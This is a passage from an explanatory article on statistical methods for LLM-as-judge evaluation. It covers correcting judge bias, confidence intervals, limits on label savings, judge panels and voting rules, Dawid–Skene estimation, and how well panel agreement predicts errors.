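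|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 60% | 44.0% |
| 70% | 89.7% | 72% | 60.4% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 84% | 76.8% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 90% | 85.0% |

The lenient judge would give a system that is always wrong a score of 75%. It also makes systems look much more alike than they are. Two systems with true rates of 50% and 70% appear as 85.5% and 89.7%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2. Any gap shrinks by the factor $s + c - 1$, which is 0.21 for this judge. (Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J.)

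A judge's score can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the score is too high when a system's true rate is below $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$ and too low when it is above. This threshold is 75% for the middle judge and about 95% for the lenient one. For the strict judge it is 17%, so that judge's score is too low for nearly every system.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. If the judge made the same kinds of errors on every system, its ranking would be right even though its scores would be wrong. But suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 84 of its own answers are right. System A gets the same 84 right plus 6 more, and system B gets them right plus 10 more. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong because they differ from its own, and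 accepts the remaining wrong answers because they match its own. System A therefore gets 94 instead of its true score of 90, and system B gets 90 instead of 94.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the truth on a share $r$ of the answers can misstate a system's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. At 90% agreement, one system's score could be 10 points too high and another's 10 points too low, so without further information, only a gap of more than 20 points between their judged scores shows which is better. The best models usually differ by a few points at most, and ranking them reliably on this basis would take an agreement rate above 99%.

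### How uncertain is the corrected score?

Estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled answers are never exact, and the correction magnifies their errors. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

$$\text{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

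where $n$ is the number of answers the judge grades, $m_0$ the number of incorrect answers that people have labeled, and $m_1$ the number of correct ones. The first term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, and the judge can make it tiny by grading more answers. The other two come from the estimated specificity and sensitivity, and only more human labels can reduce them. Everything is divided by the square of $s+c-1$, so a poor judge inflates all three.

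Suppose the lenient judge accepts 89.7% of 1,000 answers, and people have labeled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to measure its error rates. The corrected score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. With the middle judge, the interval would be about 9 points either way. If the same people had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the system, without the judge, it would be about 6 points.

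Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge's corrected score is more precise than human grading alone. If the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited supply of answers to grade, both figures must be above about 85%. At about 85%, the judge helps only when about half of the answers are correct. At 90%, it helps when between 17 and 83% are correct, and at 95%, when between 6 and 94% are correct.

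None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, met this standard, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is apparently an easier test. Both tests concern preferences, so the figures for factual grading could differ.

The correction can at least give a reliable interval for the true rate. Lee and colleagues' intervals, which include a small-sample adjustment, contained the true rate in about 95% of 10,000 simulated evaluations with the middle judge. Intervals based on the raw score almost never did, except when the true rate was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel out.

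They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The middle judge accepts 30% of the answers, as it would if every answer were wrong. The estimated true rate is therefore close to zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. By the variance formula, a system with a true rate of 70% would need about 540 labels for the same precision.

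Dividing the labels well between correct and incorrect answers saves some labeling. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten of each to see which of the judge's error rates is higher, then choosing how many more of each to label. When the judge accepts most answers, the labels should go mainly to correct answers, unless the judge is much worse at recognizing incorrect ones.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the share of wrong answers is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two error rates to convert that limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge rejects. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong, the lenient judge should reject at most 6.1% of all answers (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.04). In practice, the limit has to be lower to allow for chance.

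### Error rates that differ between systems

Lee and colleagues show that researchers can measure a judge's error rates once, on labeled answers from one system, and use them to correct the scores of other systems. This works even when the other systems are much better or worse than the first, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Fiedler's results show that a judge may accept one model's correct answers more often than another's. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 was the better model, as the table shows (figures in percent).

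| Estimate from Mistral Large's verdicts, biology | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen 2.5's labels for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own labels | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 |

(The differences are medians from repeated resampling, so they don't always equal the gap between the two columns.)

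The raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Correcting with each model's own labels removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. In law, the judge was so close to guessing that correcting with Gemma 3's own labels gave a score of 2%, when the true rate was 33%.

PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, a different way of combining a few human labels with many verdicts. In the basic method, people label a random sample of the system's answers, and the judge's average error on that sample is subtracted from the score it gives on all the answers. If the judge accepts 90% of all the answers, and also 90% of the sample, but people accept only 71% of the sample, the judge's error is 19 points and the corrected score is 71%. PPI++ also gives the judge less weight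 when its verdicts are less informative, so with a useless judge the result is the estimate from the human labels alone. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, and put Gemma 3's score in law at 37%. But it needs new labels for every system, and its estimate in biology was 10 points off.

Unlike PPI++, Jain and colleagues' regression risks error by assuming that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system. The same 14 models write and judge the feedback, which gives 196 acceptance rates, and each should follow the equation for $p$ above. The regression fits 14 true rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities to these acceptance rates, using human labels for some of the models to anchor the result. With labels for five models, its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

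The assumption evidently held well enough for the programming feedback, where the six labeled models were all fairly good, with 86 to 95% of their feedback valid. Fiedler's biology results suggest that it won't always hold. Before using the same error rates for every system, it is sensible to label some answers from each and check whether the judge's error rates differ. When the error rates depend on something measurable, such as the length of the answer, Lee and colleagues recommend correcting each group of answers separately and then averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate itself and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between groups of answers.

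### How many human labels can a judge save?

A better correction method might seem to be the way out, but Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any such method can achieve. They consider every unbiased estimate that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of a judge's verdicts. The judge can make the labels count for at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. PPI++ reaches this limit when the judge's verdicts are practically unlimited.

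They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the accuracy of the system it grades. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. To see why, suppose a system is right 95% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge makes twice as many mistakes as the system, so most of the disagreements between them are the judge's mistakes, and human labels are needed to find the ones that are not.

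A factor of 2 is the best case. For the lenient judge on the programming feedback, 92.5% of which was valid, the formula gives a factor of 1.06, so the judge saves about 6% of the labels even though it is right 91% of the time.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof applies whenever a new system answers correctly more often than the judge grades its answers correctly.

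The limit of 2 does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it often is when the judge has a good reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o answered 72% of the questions correctly, and the judge, which had the official answers, judged 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers correctly. The formula gives a factor of about 2.3, so 100 human labels combined with that judge's verdicts could be worth up to 230 human labels alone.

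## How do several judges' votes become a verdict and a confidence?

A judge that is wrong about one answer in ten doesn't show which ones it got wrong. Developers therefore use panels, hoping that the majority will be right more often than a single judge and that disagreement will show which verdicts need checking.

### Taking a vote

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Give the question, the answer and any reference or context to $J$ judges, and collect $J$ verdicts. The judges don't see one another's verdicts.
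2. Take the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts, an odd $J$ rules out ties.
3. Report the vote share as the confidence.

The meaning of disagreement among judges depends on how the judges differ. If a panel consists of repeated runs of one model with one prompt, the runs differ only because the model generates its words partly at random. Disagreement then shows that the model could easily have given the other verdict. An error that the model makes on every run produces no disagreement, so the panel can't reveal it.

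Running the model with several prompts also tests whether its verdict depends on the wording or order of the text. Ba and colleagues combined two orders of the answers with three sets of criteria (standard, strict, and one that told the judge to check the facts first). This gave six verdicts per model, though all six drew on the same knowledge.

Different models may have learned different facts, so a panel of them can expose one model's mistake. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives an example in which Mistral 7B judged the answer that Hermann Müller was the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. The answer matched the reference, but Mistral rejected it and gave Gustav Stresemann as the foreign minister. When Mistral answered the question itself, it named a third man, Matthias Erzberger. Another model is unlikely to make exactly this mistake, but models that have learned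 the same error will still agree.

A panel of different models can also miss a problem with the prompt. In one of Ba and colleagues' examples, every judge on a large panel preferred the same one of two chatbot replies, but the human rater preferred the other. The estimated effect of swapping the order of the replies was among the largest in the data.

### Vote entropy

Some studies report vote entropy instead of vote share. For two possible verdicts and a vote share of $v$, it is

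$$H(v) = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v).$$

Vote entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for a 4–1 vote, 0.97 for a 3–2 vote and 1 for an even split. It falls as the majority's share of the vote rises from 0.5 to 1, so entropy and vote share rank answers from safest to riskiest in the same order and have the same AUROC.

Vote share and entropy can differ when there are more than two labels. Suppose the judges can also choose "not attempted". A 3–2–0 split and a 3–1–1 split both have a vote share of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

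Neither measure shows how sure the individual judges were. Suppose five judges each give the verdict "correct" a probability of 0.99 for one answer and 0.55 for another. Both votes are unanimous, so both have a vote entropy of zero. Ba and colleagues also calculate the panel's predictive entropy, which applies the same formula to the average of the judges' probabilities. It would be 0.08 for the first answer and 0.99 for the second.

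### How accurate would independent judges be?

Suppose each judge is right with probability $a$, and whether one judge is right says nothing about whether another is. The majority of an odd number of judges is then right with probability

$$P_J = \sum_{k=(J+1)/2}^{J} \binom{J}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{J-k}.$$

If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance is 41.0% for exactly four and 32.8% for all five. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, so the panel makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as one judge. The table gives the majority's accuracy for other cases.

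| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

This calculation is the basis of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

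Language models often make the same mistakes, so real panels usually fall short of these figures. Hiding the judges' verdicts from each other does not make the verdicts independent, because the judges may still rely on the same misleading evidence.

The accuracy assumption can also fail. Another common version of the theorem assumes that voters are independent given the correct verdict, and that each is right more than half the time whichever verdict is correct. For judges, this means that sensitivity and specificity must both be above 50%. The lenient judge from the programming study has a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 25%, so it does not meet this condition. A majority vote of five independent judges like it would accept 99.9% of correct answers but reject only 10% of incorrect ones, compared with 25% for a single judge.

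An average can hide the same problem. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions but only 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a popular misconception. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. Even if the judges' errors are independent on each question, a majority of five will be right 85.7% of the time, not the 94.2% expected if each judge were 80% accurate on every question. Adding more judges would eventually bring the figure down toward 80%, because a very large panel would be right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the others.

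### Why a vote share is not a probability

A vote share can be badly calibrated because the chance that a verdict is right also depends on the judges' error rates and on how many of the answers are correct.

Suppose five independent judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so each vote for "correct" multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 3. It rejects 10% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, so each vote for "incorrect" divides the odds by 7. In general, if $k$ of $J$ judges accept the answer, Bayes' rule gives

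$$\text{odds after the vote} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{s}{1-c}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-s}{c}\right)^{J-k},$$

where $\theta$, $s$ and $c$ are again the true share of correct answers, the sensitivity and the specificity.

If 80% of all answers are correct, the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1 before the vote. A 3–2 vote for "correct" multiplies those odds by 27/49, which gives about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% probability that the answer is correct. If only half are correct, the same vote gives odds of 0.55 to 1, or 36%. For each possible vote, the table shows the chance that the majority verdict is right.

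| Vote | Vote share | If 80% of answers are correct | If 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 for "correct" | 0.6 | 69% | 36% |
| 4–1 for "correct" | 0.8 | 98% | 92% |
| 5–0 for "correct" | 1.0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 3–2 for "incorrect" | 0.6 | 91% | 97% |
| 4–1 for "incorrect" | 0.8 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 5–0 for "incorrect" | 1.0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even with the same five judges, a vote share of 0.6 can therefore correspond to anything from a 36% to a 97% chance that the answer is correct. When half of the answers are correct, a 3–2 vote for "correct" is evidence that the answer is wrong. These judges accept wrong answers fairly often but seldom reject right ones, so two rejections outweigh three acceptances.

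The number of judges matters too. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 and half of the answers are correct. Each vote for one verdict cancels a vote for the other, so only the margin counts. The majority has an 80% chance of being right in both a 3–2 vote and a 50–49 vote, although the majority's vote shares are 0.6 and about 0.51. In a 4–1 vote, the majority has a vote share of 0.8 but a 98.5% chance of being right.

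These probabilities assume that the judges make errors independently. If the five judges in the table always gave the same verdict, a unanimous vote for "correct" would be no stronger evidence than one judge's vote. With half of the answers correct, it would be right 75% of the time instead of 99.6%. A developer can't know which figure is closer to a panel's actual accuracy without testing the panel on answers whose correctness is known.

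### Weighting the votes

When some judges are better than others, their votes should count for more. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for independent judges. A judge that is right with probability $a$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a},$$

and the verdict with the larger total weight wins. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite verdict.

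Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and four others are right 70% of the time. The weights are 2.20 for the best judge and 0.85 for each of the others. If the best judge and one other accept an answer and the other three reject it, the weights total 3.05 for accepting and 2.55 for rejecting, so the panel accepts it. The panel overrules the best judge only when all four others disagree with it. With these weights, the panel is right 91.7% of the time. A simple majority of the same judges is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone.

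*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that if all the judges are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a simple majority is the best rule. Weighting therefore can't improve a panel of repeated runs of the same judge.

The weights are estimated from labeled answers, and they can be misleading when there are only a few. A judge that is right on all of its first three answers would get an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) avoids this by adding one to the number of right verdicts and one to the number of wrong ones. A judge with 9 right verdicts out of 10 then gets a weight of log(10/2), or 1.61, and one with 90 out of 100 gets log(91/11), or 2.11. A judge with no labeled verdicts gets a weight of zero.

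One weight per judge is enough only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. For the judges in the Bayes example, a vote for "correct" should have a weight of log 3 (1.10) and a vote for "incorrect" a weight of log 7 (1.95).

### Estimating accuracy without labels

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They wanted to know how often clinicians make mistakes when several assess the same patients. The method also works for LLM judges, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the raters can be different models or different prompts.

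Dawid–Skene estimation starts from the votes and goes back and forth between two calculations:

1. For each answer, take the fraction of judges that accepted it as a first estimate of the probability that it is correct.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the overall share of correct answers.
3. Use Bayes' rule and the new error rates to recalculate each answer's probability.
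4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five judges vote on four answers, which receive 5, 4, 2 and 1 votes for "correct". The starting probabilities are the vote shares, 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which give an expected 2.4 correct answers and 1.6 incorrect ones. A judge that accepts the first, second and fourth answers has accepted 2.0 of the 2.4 correct answers, so its estimated sensitivity is 83%. It has rejected only the third answer, which accounts for 0.6 of the 1.6 incorrect ones, so its estimated specificity is 38%. In the next round, a vote for "correct" from this judge will have little effect on an answer's probability.

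The result is a probability for each answer, which can serve as both a verdict and a confidence. Ba and colleagues run the calculation for up to 200 rounds and add a small constant to the counts to avoid extreme estimates. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" everywhere fits the votes equally well, so they choose the version that agrees better with the majority.

The method's main weakness is that it estimates each judge's reliability only from which judges agree with each other. If four judges share a false belief and the fifth does not, the method will rate the fifth as unreliable. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent for a given true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) says this assumption is often implausible for LLM judges and that weighted voting needs it too.

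*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested Dawid–Skene estimation and accuracy-weighted voting on nine LLM judges, which mostly judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Even with access to the correct labels, the two methods closed at most 11% of this gap, or about 2.4 points.

Dawid–Skene estimation also needs categories that fit the task. "Correct" and "incorrect" usually fit, but quality ratings may not. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality varies continuously, sorting it into classes leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and a plain average of the ratings can be more accurate.

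### Letting a minority reject an answer

If judges are too lenient, a simpler remedy is to reject an answer even when only a minority object. The table applies three such rules to the five independent judges from the Bayes example.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 80% are correct | Accuracy if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes to reject (majority) | 99.1% | 83.7% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
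| Two votes to reject | 91.9% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 94.4% |
| One vote to reject | 59.0% | 99.8% | 67.2% | 79.4% |

The best rule depends on the share of answers that are correct. A majority vote works best when 80% are correct, and a veto by two judges works best when half are. A developer may prefer a stricter rule if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests the strictest rule, in which a panel accepts a database query written by a model only if every judge agrees.

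Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto on the programming feedback that 14 models had judged, rejecting feedback if at least four judges called it invalid. Specificity rose from 19.2% with a majority vote to 30.9% with the veto, while sensitivity was still 95.5%. They also compared the estimated share of valid feedback with the true share for each of the six labeled models. The largest error was 2.8 percentage points with the veto and 4.8 with the majority vote.

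The 4.8 points were measured after the team repaired what it could of the data. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable at first, mostly because the output did not follow the required format. Before the repair, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points. The veto hardly changed, since it counts only votes to reject and a missing verdict is not one. A rule that requires a large number of votes to accept differs from the veto because it treats every missing verdict as a vote to reject.

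A veto can't catch mistakes that every judge misses. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no threshold could have caught it. Lowering the threshold to a single vote would also have rejected much of the valid feedback, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of it. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four votes by comparing the results with human labels, so it may not suit other tasks.

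### Calling a third judge only when two disagree

The first two judges on a panel of three usually agree. They then have a majority, so the third vote can't change the verdict. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) therefore asks two judges first and calls a third only if those two disagree. The verdicts are the same as if all three had voted every time.

*DAFE*, an earlier version of the paper, used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 to break ties. All three saw a reference answer. The first two disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers to TriviaQA questions and up to 44.3% on FreshQA. At those rates, the method needs an average of 2.2 verdicts per answer on TriviaQA and 2.4 on FreshQA, instead of three. The percentage reduction in cost can be larger than the reduction in verdicts if the third judge is the most expensive.

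Badshah and Sajjad compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three human graders, on answers by four models to questions from four datasets. The three judges together had a higher Cohen's kappa than any single judge in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama's answers to NQ-Open questions, for example, the judges had kappas of 0.83, 0.74 and 0.79 individually and 0.93 together. An improvement this large is possible only if the judges make many of their mistakes on different answers. Giving the judges a reference answer probably helped, because when one judge misreads the reference, another may read it correctly.

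Using a third judge only when the first two disagree saves calls but loses some information about confidence. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the first two agree on 82% of the answers, and their shared verdict is right 98.8% of the time. When they disagree, the third judge decides, and the verdict is right 90% of the time. The method can therefore separate more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. But when the first two judges agree, it can't tell whether a third vote would have made the result 3–0 or 2–1, so it misses any dissent that might have revealed a shared mistake.

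### Several small judges or one large one?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. GPT-4 was the usual judge at the time. The team, at the AI company Cohere, instead took a majority vote among three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All the judges compared answers with a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

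| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Most of this advantage came from the choice of models rather than the vote. Claude 3 Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, and the panel was at most 0.014 better than its best member and slightly worse on HotpotQA.

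GPT-4's poor result was also partly due to the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. On Natural Questions, its kappa was 0.518 with no worked examples, 0.627 with the standard examples, and 0.725 when the prompt also included an instruction not to "overthink". Adding this instruction closed about 70% of the remaining gap between GPT-4 and the panel, but it made GPT-3.5 much worse.

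A better argument for the panel is that nobody had to know in advance which small model was best, since Haiku led on two datasets and Command R on the third. The panel was also fairer to the systems it graded. On a harder set of HotpotQA questions, the differences between its scores for the systems and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On another dataset, each judge that graded its own model's answers overrated them more than any other judge did.

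FACTS Parametric, a 2025 test of what models know without searching, uses a single large judge. Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each response with the reference three times. They average the three grades, so a response graded correct twice and incorrect once gets two thirds of a point. They also tried a panel that took one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The panel ranked the tested models in the same order, so they kept the single judge because it was simpler to maintain.

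The same rankings don't prove that the two panels gave the same verdicts on individual responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also supplied one of the three grades in the mixed panel, which made agreement more likely. For a leaderboard, though, the order of the models is the main result, and comparing a short answer with a checked reference is easy for a strong judge. Using three grades from one model can reduce the effect of its random errors but not its consistent ones, so there is more reason to use different models when the judges have no reference or when individual verdicts matter.

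## Does a larger vote share mean a verdict is more likely to be right?

Developers often treat agreement among judges as a measure of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence. In experiments, verdicts with larger vote shares are usually right more often, but many wrong verdicts also have large vote shares, and the share can differ from the actual chance of being right by 20 percentage points or more.

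### Ranking and calibration

A vote share can be good at ranking verdicts from safest to riskiest and still be badly calibrated. The reverse is also possible.

Suppose a panel of five judges gives 1,000 verdicts, with these results:

| Vote | Vote share | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 15 points |
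| 5–0 | 1.0 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 20 points |

Accuracy rises with each additional vote, so the vote share ranks these verdicts fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.65. But the vote share overstates accuracy at every level, most of all when the panel is unanimous. The expected calibration error, a common measure of this, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 20, or 16.5 points.

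The panel is right 695 times out of 1,000. A score that gave every verdict a confidence of 69.5% would have a calibration error of zero, but it would not help anyone choose which verdicts to check. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because right and wrong verdicts would get the same score.

Anyone with enough labeled answers can fix the panel's calibration by replacing the shares 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 with the measured accuracies of 50, 65 and 80%. This doesn't change the order of the verdicts, so the AUROC is still 0.65. The 100 unanimous verdicts that are wrong still get the same score as the 400 that are right, and separating them requires information that the votes don't contain.

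*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that someone who has time to check only the 50 riskiest verdicts needs a good ranking but no calibration. Accepting every verdict that has at least a 95% chance of being right requires calibration as well as a good ranking.

Gulati and Wunder also show what AUROC leaves out. Let $R(m)$ be the share of all errors that a reviewer finds by checking the riskiest fraction $m$ of the verdicts, and let $e$ be the overall error rate. Then

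$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{e}{2} + (1-e)\,\text{AUROC}.$$

The left side is the share of errors found, averaged over every possible amount of checking. For the panel above it is 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the reviewer picked verdicts at random. This average gives checking 80% of the verdicts as much weight as checking 5%, although few people would check 80%. In one of their experiments, two scores had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but checking only 5% of the answers found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with one score than with the other. The error rate among the safest verdicts is therefore worth examining as well as the AUROC.

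### How well votes rank a panel's mistakes

In October 2026, Ba and colleagues tested how well several scores predict when a panel's majority is wrong. They used five benchmarks, in all of which each judge chooses between two options. Two are factual. In HaluEval the judges look for hallucinations, and in MMLU they judge answers to multiple-choice questions. Chatbot Arena and LLMEval² record which of two replies people prefer, and LLMBar tests whether a reply follows its instructions.

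The table gives each score's AUROC and, in brackets, the error rate among the half of the items that the score ranks as safest. Vote entropy ranks verdicts in the same order as vote share. Predictive entropy uses the average of the judges' probabilities. The team devised the combined score.

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Vote entropy | Predictive entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
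| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 0.667 (12.9%) | 0.728 (8.1%) | 0.732 (7.9%) |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 0.744 (9.8%) | 0.787 (7.9%) | 0.794 (6.2%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 0.625 (25.2%) | 0.674 (22.9%) | 0.696 (19.5%) |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 0.585 (31.1%) | 0.623 (29.0%) | 0.654 (23.8%) |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 0.523 (19.7%) | 0.553 (19.0%) | 0.632 (16.0%) |

A verdict with a larger vote share is more likely to be right, and the effect is strongest on the two factual benchmarks. On MMLU, the majority was wrong on 9.8% of the items in the half with the most agreement and, by subtraction, on about 36% of those in the other half. On HaluEval the figures were 12.9% and about 26%, so about one in eight verdicts was wrong even in the half with the most agreement. On LLMEval², vote entropy was hardly better than guessing at predicting whether a verdict was right, although each test there had only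 40 items.

Votes are a coarse measure of confidence. Six judges can split in only four ways, from 6–0 to 3–3, so many right and wrong verdicts have the same vote share. The judges' probabilities break these ties. Of HaluEval's 4,000 test items, the 2,000 ranked safest by predictive entropy, which uses these probabilities, included about 162 mistakes, compared with 258 in the 2,000 ranked safest by vote entropy.

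However, probabilities are not always better than votes. Ba and colleagues also measured how unsure each judge was and averaged the results. On MMLU this average had an AUROC of 0.693, lower than vote entropy's. The average is low whenever all the judges are confident, even if they disagree, whereas predictive entropy is high in that case. Dawid–Skene estimation, which weights the votes by each judge's estimated reliability, did about as well as plain votes on the factual benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.674 and 0.730.

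### What the combined score adds

The combined score is called SCUR, for Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk. It starts from a statistical model of the judges' probabilities. The model estimates how strongly the panel favors one option on each item, how closely each judge usually follows the panel, and how much a change in the prompt shifts the probabilities. It can then predict what probability a judge should give from what the other judges gave. SCUR takes three signals from these predictions:

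- *Uncertainty* is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is high when the panel as a whole leans neither way.
- *Mismatch* measures how far the judges' actual probabilities are from the predictions. It is highest when a judge confidently favors one option and the other judges' responses point to the other. It also rises when judges are simply unsure.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the predicted probabilities change when the two answers swap places or the judging criteria change.

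The method turns each signal into a percentile between 0 and 1 by comparing the item with others from the same benchmark. If the percentiles are $z_U$, $z_C$ and $z_S$, the risk is

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}.$$

A single percentile close to 1 makes the risk high because it brings the whole product close to zero. HaluEval and MMLU have no versions with changed prompts, so their scores use only uncertainty and mismatch, with a square root in place of the cube root. On one HaluEval item, five of the six judges chose the wrong option, a vote share of 0.83. The two percentiles were 0.999 and 0.988, which gives a risk of $1 - \sqrt{0.001 \times 0.012}$, or more than 0.99, although the vote share alone would suggest the verdict was fairly safe.

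SCUR measures only how risky an item is relative to others, so this number does not mean a 99% chance of error. The study tests how well SCUR ranks items and does not test its calibration, but the score requires no labeled answers.

Compared with predictive entropy, SCUR raised the average AUROC across the five benchmarks from 0.673 to 0.702 and cut the average error rate in the safest half of the items from 17.4% to 14.7%. Most of this gain came from the preference and instruction-following tasks. On HaluEval and MMLU, SCUR raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. For factual verdicts, then, most of the improvement comes from using probabilities instead of votes, and the rest of the method adds little, at least without the sensitivity signal. The ranking also works with voting rules other than a simple majority. Across the benchmarks and five voting rules, keeping only the safest half of the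 items raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points.

### When nearly all the judges agree

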